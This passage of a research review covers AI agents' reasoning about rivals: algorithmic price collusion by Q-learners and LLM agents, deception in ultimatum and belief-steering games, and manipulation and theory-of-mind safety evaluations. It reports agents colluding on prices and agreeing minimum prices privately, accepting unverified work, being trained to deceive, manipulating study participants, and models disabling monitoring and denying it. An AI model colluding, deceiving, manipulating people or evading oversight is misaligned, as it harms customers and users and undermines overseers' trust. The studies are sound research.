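The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest result gets. A "situation" is a record of all the firms' recent prices. With two firms, 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table has 225 situations and 3,375 scores. The agent treats the rival's last price as part of the situation, as an ice-cream seller might treat the weather. It doesn't predict the rival's next price or represent the rival's goals.

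The agents usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one firm cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier price. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms, though still substantial. The agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, but their prices started to rise much earlier.

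Calvano and colleagues count high prices as evidence of collusion only when a system of rewards and punishments makes it unprofitable to cut prices. In an older study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners also kept prices up by holding back output, but they had no memory and so couldn't have punished anyone. Those programs had probably just failed to learn their best strategy.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, raise a similar doubt about Calvano and colleagues' agents. They trained agents in the same way. When they forced one agent to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, as before. But when they forced one agent to raise its price, the other also cut its price, even though it would have gained customers by doing nothing. The apparent punishment may therefore be a general reaction to any disturbance. The collusion also depended on both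 agents having the same settings. When one kept exploring for longer, it learned to exploit the other, which had already settled on a fixed strategy.

Even programs with no information that they have a rival can end up charging high prices. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied "bandit" algorithms, which track only the rewards from their own actions. Two of these algorithms repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma in which each chose a high or low price.

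Suppose each program earns 0.6 if both prices are high and 0.3 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns 0. Two identical programs with no randomness always make the same choice, so neither learns what undercutting would earn. Each learns that a high price earns 0.6 and a low price earns 0.3, and both settle on the high price. If the other program makes the same choice only with probability m, a high price earns 0.6m on average and a low price earns 0.3m + (1 − m), so the high price still looks better whenever m is above about 77%.

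Douglas and colleagues proved that identical bandit programs without randomness always end up with high prices. Programs that never stop making some random choices don't end up with high prices in the long run, while programs whose randomness fades sometimes do. Prices can therefore stay high without programs inferring each other's intentions.

### Predicting a price and predicting a reaction

Whether prediction encourages collusion depends on what the agent predicts. An agent that predicts only its rival's next price will usually do best to undercut it, but one that predicts how the rival will react to a price cut may have a reason not to undercut.

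*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests learning algorithms in a market where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. One algorithm, weighted fictitious play, forecasts the rival's price from its past prices and picks the best reply. Two copies of it ended up with competitive prices. Two copies of UCB, a bandit algorithm that ignores the rival's prices, stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the cost of production and 1 is the highest price allowed. In this comparison, the algorithm that predicted its rival led to lower prices. In one exception, fictitious play reached 0.46 on the same scale against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

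A belief about reactions can have the opposite effect. *Collusive Outcomes without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two firms that care only about their current profit, so the threat of later punishment can't influence them. Each firm considers two theories about its rival, one in which the rival's price depends on the firm's own price and one in which it doesn't. The firm estimates both from market data and gives more weight to the one that fits better.

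For example, suppose a firm that charges p sells 12 − 2p + r units, where r is the rival's price, and production is free. If the firm thinks the rival will charge 4 whatever happens, its best price is also 4, which is the competitive price. If it thinks the rival will match any price it sets, it expects to earn p(12 − p), which is highest at a price of 6, the price a monopolist would choose for both products. If both firms expect their prices to be matched, both will charge the monopoly price, although neither is threatening the other.

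In the model, this belief arises by accident. Random shocks occasionally push both prices in the same direction, and each firm infers that the other is following it. Both then raise their prices, which seems to confirm the theory. The pattern breaks down near the monopoly price, and prices drift back to the competitive level until shocks start another episode. These episodes don't recur if the firms consider only the first theory. So the high prices depend on each firm's mistaken model of its rival, even though the firms have no collusive strategy.

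Grondin and colleagues say that one of their agents learns to model its competitors directly. In practice, it is a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table, with a memory of the last ten periods and access to past market data. It adapted well when its competitor suddenly changed its pricing. When it was rewarded only for its own profit, it learned to exploit a competitor whose strategy was fixed. When the reward also gave weight to the competitor's success, it learned to keep prices high for both. The experiment therefore can't show that modelling a rival leads to collusion, because the reward in the collusive version already favoured collusion.

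### Fear of price wars

Language models may start with expectations about rivals, since their training text includes a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The prompts instructed the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents weren't told how demand worked or that their competitor was a program. In each period, they wrote down plans and insights for their next turn.

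Prices quickly rose above the competitive level and stayed there, but small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high they went. One version included repeated reminders to avoid anything that undermined profit, while the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. The first version led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also knew that undercutting increases sales. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

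The agents tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts that faded over several periods. To test whether agents also avoided cutting prices because they expected such a response, Fish and colleagues chose three sentences that agents had written about avoiding price wars. They rewound each game to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with one of these sentences, deleted its insights and let it choose a price again. The agents chose substantially higher prices than they had originally.

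This is unusually direct evidence, because the edit changed what the agent had written about its rival while the market stayed the same. But the sentences combined a prediction with advice to avoid drastic price drops because they might start a price war, so the agent may simply have followed the advice. A plan with only the prediction "the competitor will match any cut" would be a better test. Also, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so fear of them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

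Lee's results give another reason for caution. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude agents in 4%, but markets with only Claude agents were far more collusive than markets with only DeepSeek agents. An agent may mention a price war because it is trying to avoid one or because it is already in one.

Firms may also make collusion more stable by improving their agents' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for two pricing agents to increase their profits. Total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to its monopoly level. The revised instructions also worked in markets that weren't used to develop them. However, both agents received the same instructions, whereas real competitors would normally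 write their own.

### Different models in the same market

Real competitors may also use models from different companies. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All ran with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Each type of market had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the table shows averages for the last 50. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

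| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
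| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT-only markets had the lowest index and the highest prices. In most runs, their prices drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt both the firms and their customers. Mixing models didn't generally reduce collusion. Adding Gemini seemed to increase it, while the market with one of each model came close to competition. On Lee's main statistical test, though, no effect of mixing remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

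Much of this pattern seems to come from the models' default behavior. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then nearly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. High prices therefore persisted with little punishment for undercutting, so it is doubtful that they meet Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion.

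The models that kept prices high didn't gain the most from it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) instead varied the circumstances of agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to consider long-term profits, while "myopic" agents focused on the short term.

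| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one larger model and one smaller | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

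The effect of patience fits the earlier calculation, since the threat of a price war does little to deter an agent that puts little weight on future profits. The data result is the most relevant to the role of prediction. The agent with less data had limited access to its competitor's past prices, which made it harder to notice a price cut and respond. The price increase fell from 22% to 7%. For these agents, unlike the bandit programs, information about the rival seems to have mattered a great deal.

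The number of sellers didn't have a consistent effect on prices, because three sellers raised them more (36%) than two did (22%). These percentages may not be directly comparable, however. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is 54% above the competitive price with four firms, but would be only about 31% above it with two. If Keppo and colleagues' markets behave similarly, the larger increase with three sellers might not mean that they coordinated more closely.

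The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed, so a difference in ability didn't prevent collusion. The language models coordinated less easily with Q-learners. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learners can't interpret the language models' pricing signals.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues' language models kept prices high when they received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models received only a summary of their own results and chose a range of prices for many periods at once. The second setup gave the models less information about the rival, but it also changed how often and in what form they set prices, so the effect may not come from the information alone.

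### With and without a private channel

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game in August 2026. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

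The agents had no direct way to communicate, but they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it didn't publish the prices. Competition can also make sellers with equal costs charge the same price, so the matching alone doesn't show that customers paid too much. It also doesn't show that the agents were predicting each other. Anthropic presents the result as an example of how copies of a model tend to act alike. Douglas and colleagues' bandits show that acting alike can be enough to keep prices high.

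### Does collusion outlast its reward?

A company that discovers collusion might remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies, though mainly in a code-checking task. Two agents each judged whether the other had done its work correctly. The rules allowed an agent to accept the work only after reading a complete log, but logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so following the rules meant rejecting everything. However, the agents earned points for correct judgements, so accepting usually earned more. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted.

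The experiment changed one thing at a time for pairs of pricing agents that had already started colluding. The three columns show how often the pairs still colluded.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards had ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards ended, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards ended, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |

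When Cahyono replaced one agent, the newcomer followed the rules, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. If the rewards continued, the newcomer often started accepting it too. GPT-6-Luna behaved the same when told it had a new partner, so it seems to have learned that a summary was good enough, rather than relying on a prediction about its old partner. When the agents could send complete logs, they went back to rejecting faulty work almost every time.

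"Collusion" may not be the right word for ignoring a rule that nobody could sensibly follow, and Cahyono accepts that this began as a reasonable adaptation. The results also provide little evidence about pricing. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, three of five two-firm markets became collusive. Replacing one firm in the pilot disrupted the pattern, but prices rose because new agents started above the monopoly price. By contrast, earlier research that Cahyono cites found that collusion between Q-learners breaks down with an unfamiliar rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with.

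### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues, whose 2024 study Lee summarises, looked at places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did, as one would expect if the programs learned to avoid competing with each other. Grondin and colleagues point out that margins could also have risen because stations adopted better pricing methods in general at the same time. That explains less well why margins did not rise when only one station adopted the software.

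The study doesn't reveal how the programs worked, so it can't show whether they predicted their rivals. Pricing software can also raise prices without collusion. Research by Brown and MacKay, also cited by Lee, found that all sellers' prices rise when some can change their prices faster than others.

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared people with self-learning algorithms by having both set prices in the same simulated markets in a laboratory experiment. With two firms, replacing people with algorithms either raised prices or left them about the same. With three, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

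Companies are starting to use language models in real markets. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research finding that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

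### Why competition law fits badly

US law against price-fixing generally requires proof of an agreement. Without one, competitors that charge the same high price don't break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, even if each knows what the others are doing. This rule makes some sense for people, since a shop owner can hardly avoid noticing the prices across the street, but it leaves little to prosecute when separate programs arrive at high prices on their own.

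Courts sometimes infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence called "plus factors", such as signs of regular communication or decisions that would be against a firm's interests unless its rivals had agreed to do the same. Douglas and colleagues' bandits would provide no such evidence, because they never communicate, act only on their own results and have no information that a competitor exists. Language-model agents leave more of a record. An agreement in a private channel, like the one in Anthropic's test, looks much more like ordinary price-fixing, although it may be unclear whether the companies that own the agents have agreed to anything. A written plan to avoid a price war is weaker evidence, since a manager acting alone might reasonably write the same thing.

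Holding companies responsible for what their software does would avoid some of these problems. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Deciding which company to blame would still be hard. In Lee's mixed markets, the firm whose agent kept the price high usually earned less than the firms that followed with slightly lower prices.

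Governments have had a clearer target when competitors share private data or use the same software. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, focused on information-sharing, and Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024, also focused on algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. Grondin and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission brief arguing that existing rules already cover competitors that use the same pre-trained algorithm or agree on its settings. None of this would obviously apply to Fish and colleagues' agents, which worked separately and saw only prices that any customer could see.

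Brown and MacKay have proposed a stricter rule that would stop pricing algorithms from responding to competitors' prices at all. This would remove most of the information an agent needs to predict its rivals, and experiments by Keppo and colleagues suggest that it could lower prices in some markets. But it would also ban fictitious play, which used rivals' prices to compete, and allow the bandits that kept prices high without using them. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* similarly warns that checking whether an algorithm uses competitors' past prices may not be enough to detect collusion. Douglas and colleagues' results suggest that a rule could instead require algorithms to keep some randomness permanently. Firms would have little reason to do this voluntarily, because a program that never stops experimenting keeps making choices that have already proved unprofitable.

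## Can the same ability protect an agent from being exploited?

Rules on pricing software protect customers by limiting what sellers' agents can do. Potential victims could also protect themselves by working out what the other side intends. This is hardest when the other side reasons more deeply than they do, because it can then predict what they will infer and mislead them.

### Fooling a shallower reasoner

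*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver is an order-1 reasoner (the paper counts from −1 and calls this level 0). It knows of two kinds of sender:

- A bargaining sender opens with an offer near zero, then offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. It also has a minimum share that it wants to keep, either 0.1 or 0.5.
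- A random sender offers anything from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, whatever the receiver does.

The receiver should refuse early offers from a bargaining sender to push later offers up. It should accept every offer from a random sender, because refusing gains nothing. It can usually tell the two senders apart from the first offer.

An order-2 sender can predict all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The receiver still believes the sender is random because a random sender is just as likely to offer 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, with a probability of (1/11)³ for each sequence. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

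Bayes' rule can only shift probability between the types on the receiver's list, and this sender isn't on it. Adding this sender would make the receiver an order-3 reasoner, which an order-4 sender could fool. Recursive models always have this limit, because an agent can't contain a complete model of an opponent that contains a complete model of the agent.

### Detecting behaviour that fits no known type

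The receiver can still notice that something is wrong, even if it can't work out what. The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) adds an alarm to the interactive POMDPs described earlier. After each offer, the receiver checks every type of sender on its list:

1. It simulates 200 games against a sender of that type.
2. It compresses the real series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated series. A long run of identical offers compresses much better than a random series.
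3. It compares its total earnings with its earnings in the simulated games.
4. If either result is unusually high or low, it rules out that type for the rest of the game.

Once the receiver has ruled out every type of sender, it refuses all further offers, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. This hurts both players, but the threat is effective because the sender, which reasons more deeply, can simulate the receiver's checks and so knows that too much greed will end the game.

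With one choice of settings, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and pay enough to be convincing. Narrowing the gap didn't always leave the receiver better off than the "sucker payoff" of 0.1 per round that Alon and colleagues use for comparison. Against the sender with the lower minimum, the receiver earned more than this under most settings, and twice as much under the best. Against the sender whose minimum was 0.5, the receiver earned less than 0.1 under all but the loosest settings, although the sender lost heavily too.

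The alarm also went off against truly random senders. With the settings that produced the 40% reduction, the receiver's total earnings had to fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A random sender has about a 60% chance of failing that check in any given round, and one failure is enough to rule out a random sender. False alarms occurred in fewer than half of games with the loosest settings and in nearly all games with the strictest. Even the loosest settings reduced the receiver's earnings from about 0.5 per round to 0.4. An unexpectedly generous sender can also trigger the alarm.

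Alon and colleagues also tested the defence in a zero-sum game, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. The row player knows which of two payoff tables applies, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. Neither sees any payoffs until the end. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
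| **Game 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In Game 1, a straightforward row player chooses top. An order-1 column player infers that this is Game 1 and chooses middle, so neither player wins anything. An order-2 row player instead starts with bottom, as if this were Game 2. The column player then chooses left, which would be safe in Game 2 but makes it lose 4 points in Game 1.

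An order-3 column player recognises the bluff, chooses right and wins 2 points a round. Without the alarm, the row player attributes these strange choices to random error and keeps losing. With it, the row player detects that these choices fit no opponent it can model and switches to top, the move with the best worst case. The column player's best reply is then middle, and both score zero. In this example, the defence protected the row player, which had been trying to deceive its opponent, by making it play honestly.

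### Liars and lone dissenters

Language models rarely run explicit checks like these. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice an unreliable informant without being warned. In each episode, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

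As lying became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of an agent that knew which scout to ignore, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

This ability protects an agent but may not require theory of mind, because a model can find contradictions by keeping careful records. The liar also followed a script and didn't adapt to the listener. A commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, points out that real agents may have many more sources, some of which could coordinate their lies. One of Anthropic's benchmarks, for example, drops a scout once two others contradict it, so if two of the four scouts told the same lie, it could exclude an honest one.

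Anthropic's companion test shows that more suspicion would not solve the problem. In this test, the group decision described earlier, individual members knew deciding facts that the others didn't, and every model except Mythos 5 usually chose wrongly. Human groups often fail the same way, because people don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once the others seem to agree.

An agent that believed a report only if a second source confirmed it would reject many of the lying scout's claims. But it would also reject the fact that should change the group's mind, since only one member knows it. Anthropic concludes that making an agent more or less suspicious fixes one failure and worsens the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so an agent can be hard to fool and still listen to a dissenter, but it has to judge each claim and its source.

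Courts and reputation help protect people from being exploited. Courts discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and a reputation for lying harms the liar. Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. It also found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but didn't reliably act on this unless prompted.

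### Deceiving an attacker

An agent can also protect itself, or the person it works for, by deceiving the attacker. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2026) studies this with a task called ToM-SB ("theory of mind for steering beliefs"). An attacker wants to know which department and team Diana works in. It may already know her division, Operations, and it has a full list of the company's divisions, departments and teams. The defender knows Diana's real job but not what the attacker knows.

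The attacker becomes suspicious if the defender refuses to answer or falsely says that Diana works in another division. A good defender first finds out what the attacker knows, then names a wrong department within Operations. The defender succeeds only if the attacker ends up believing a false answer and learns nothing new that is true.

Xiao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-14B with two rewards, separately and together. The model earned one reward for fooling the attacker and the other, a theory-of-mind reward, for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start. In the hard cases, the attacker already had some information.

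| Defender | Fooled the attacker, hard cases | Fooled the attacker, all cases | Correct about the attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34% | 47% | 49% |
| Rewarded for theory of mind | 41% | 44% | 53% |
| Rewarded for both | 42% | 51% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained | 34% | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 27% | 51% | 50% |

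Each reward improved both abilities, and the same happened with a second model, Ministral-3-14B. Trained defenders learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew, which helps with both goals.

A further test provides more direct evidence that knowing what the attacker knows helps the defender. When Xiao and colleagues added the attacker's actual knowledge to the prompt of an untrained Qwen defender, its success in hard cases rose from 17% to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro's success across all cases rose from 59% to 99%. In the car-sale negotiations, by contrast, models gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. The information is probably easier to use in ToM-SB, because the defender can tell from it which lies the attacker would catch.

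The two-way link makes it hard to develop one ability without the other. A company that trains an assistant to track what users know, so that it can explain things better, might also make it better at deceiving them. But every defender in the experiment had instructions to mislead the attacker, including those rewarded only for theory of mind. The results therefore show that this training makes a model better at deception, but not whether it makes the model more inclined to deceive.

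The link may also be weaker in other tasks. Xiao and colleagues designed ToM-SB so that a lie works only if it fits what the attacker knows. In an early version without the shared list of possible answers, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker every time, because the attacker couldn't check Gemini's claims. Rewarding deception in that version would give a model little incentive to learn about its target's beliefs.

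A scammer could use the same training to invent stories that fit what a victim already knows. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this possible misuse, but they argue that language models can already produce misleading information easily. They take no position on whether models should be allowed to deceive other agents.

### Is defence easier than attack?

One argument for optimism is that better theory of mind should help defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to keep up a deception and adapt it as the victim responds, while the victim only has to recognise a hostile pattern once and can then leave or call for help.

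The ℵ-IPOMDP supports part of this argument, since a shallow reasoner limited a deeper one without understanding its plan. ToM-SB offers some support too, though there the defender does the deceiving and the attacker tries to detect it. When attackers had some knowledge of their own, even Gemini 3 Pro fooled them only about a third of the time. (Some of its other attempts failed because it revealed true information, not because the attacker caught it lying.)

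However, deception doesn't always take sustained effort. In the ultimatum game, one high opening offer was enough to mislead the receiver for all 12 rounds. The victim's task is also harder than the argument suggests, because it has to judge honest partners as well as hostile ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents that contact a shopping assistant are hostile. If the assistant recognises 90% of them but also misjudges 10% of the honest ones, it flags 45 hostile agents and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the agents it flags are honest.

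Experiments with social deduction games, in which some players hide their roles, also suggest that language models have been better at lying than at spotting lies. In *The Traitors* (2025), GPT-4o deceived others skillfully but was unusually easy to deceive, which suggests that deception may improve faster than detection, though the study had only ten runs per model. *WOLF* (2025) describes similar results from earlier games, including one in which GPT-4 lied convincingly but was poor at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) found that an automated detector was worse at identifying the secret mafia members in 35 games between GPT-4o agents than in 28 games between people.

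These models are old, and Mythos 5's results suggest that detection has since improved. But *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that five language model judges were only 61% to 70% accurate at telling werewolves from villagers in the game Werewolf. The study didn't check which statements were lies, so it measures how well judges recognise a role from its language. In ToM-SB, stronger attackers weren't harder to fool. An untrained Qwen defender fooled Gemini 3 Flash 36% and GPT-5.4 51% of the time.

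None of these experiments fully tests the argument. In ToM-SB, for example, the defender is told that the other side is hostile, and Xiao and colleagues use a separate filter to recognise attackers. The results so far suggest that defence has the advantage only when the target can check claims against something it already knows.

### Seeing plots that aren't there

Deeper reasoning would help the receiver in the ultimatum game recognise a sender that only pretends to be random. But Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, found that it can also lead the receiver to misread simpler senders, which they call over-mentalising. For example, if a friend doesn't return a wave, the most likely explanation is that the friend didn't see it, but someone who over-mentalises may conclude that the friend planned the snub.

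An order-3 receiver accounts for the possibility that an order-2 sender is pretending to be random, so it took five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while an order-1 receiver took two. It did worse against simple bargaining senders, which its model did not include. Their low opening offers didn't match an order-2 sender's deception, so the receiver classified these senders as random and accepted the offers. A bargaining sender raises its offer only after a refusal, so the receiver never saw evidence that would have corrected this mistake. It earned less than it could have, although the senders had not tried to deceive it.

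The order-3 receiver suspected a trick behind unpredictable behaviour only when it expected senders to act deliberately. When Alon and colleagues made all the strategic agents much more erratic, the receiver mistook a random sender for a harmless but error-prone bargainer. Alon and colleagues propose this suspicion as a possible mechanism for paranoia in people, but they tested only simulated agents.

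Reasoning too little about others can also lead an agent to see hostility where there is none. The ℵ-IPOMDP receiver raised false alarms without any deep reasoning. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, the Claude agents mistook each other's work for deliberate sabotage, and Anthropic blames the worst escalation on models that failed to consider the others' goals.

Over-mentalising might be less of a problem if agents allowed for partners with different depths of reasoning instead of assuming that everyone reasons exactly one level below them, though this would require more computation. Alon and colleagues also suggest that an agent could reason less deeply once a partner has proved honest, or gather more information before taking drastic action. For the ℵ-IPOMDP, they propose replacing the all-or-nothing alarm with a degree of confidence, so that one odd offer doesn't end the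 game.

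## Which tests can tell cooperative use from exploitative use?

A theory-of-mind test measures whether a model can work out what someone thinks, not what the model will do with the answer. The seller's assistant in the rice example would get the same score whether it split the surplus or took nearly all of it.

In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) still see a use for such scores in safety testing. In some tests, models have disabled monitoring software and then denied it. Aoshima and Akiyama want to know whether a model that does this is repeating a pattern of text or tracking what its overseers know. In their tasks, a model must first infer what a character knows, then what the character feels. In the hardest, it must infer what one character thinks about another's mind, for instance when someone hides an awkward truth to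 gain an advantage.

Older open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI did worse as the tasks got harder. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of these models showed the reasoning needed to scheme against its developers. Their conclusion is about ability, and a high score wouldn't have shown that a model was inclined to scheme. A low score isn't fully reassuring either, because, as they point out, reading a story as an outsider differs from dealing with someone directly. The adversary that steered people's choices between two squares also had no explicit model of beliefs. To find out how a model uses its abilities, researchers have to observe how it acts toward someone.

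### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

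- **Cards:** they read information cards that favoured one side.
- **Non-explicit steering:** they chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive the person or invent misinformation.
- **Explicit steering:** they chatted with Gemini, which had the same kind of goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

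Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, which covered topics such as police use of live facial recognition, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, and could ask for advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial.

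The table shows how many participants did each thing. A belief counts as strengthened if the person started out neutral or on the side that Gemini or the cards favoured, then moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counts as reversed if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios compared with the cards. For example, 2.10 means the odds of a reversal were 2.10 times as high as with the cards.

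| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| | Belief reversed | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| | Belief reversed | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
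| | Asked for advice | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| | Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| | Belief reversed | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| | Asked for advice | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini changed beliefs more than the cards did in policy and finance, with or without instructions to manipulate. Its effect on actions was smaller. The increases in petitions and investments were statistically significant, but those in donations and requests for financial advice were not. In health, Gemini had no significant effect on actions. When given only a goal, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

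The researchers conclude that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health, but this ranking depends heavily on the cards. Gemini's odds ratio of 4.76 in finance is high partly because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs. The health cards, which presented their claims as reviews from a focus group, strengthened 58%. With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The model probably accounts for part of the difference, because participants found it more repetitive and less helpful in the health conversations. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it follow its instructions more rigidly there.

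Indian participants' results differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in 5 of 12. But these comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so they don't show that Gemini was better at manipulating one group. Indian participants may have been more willing to commit money regardless of what they had read.

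### Frequency and success

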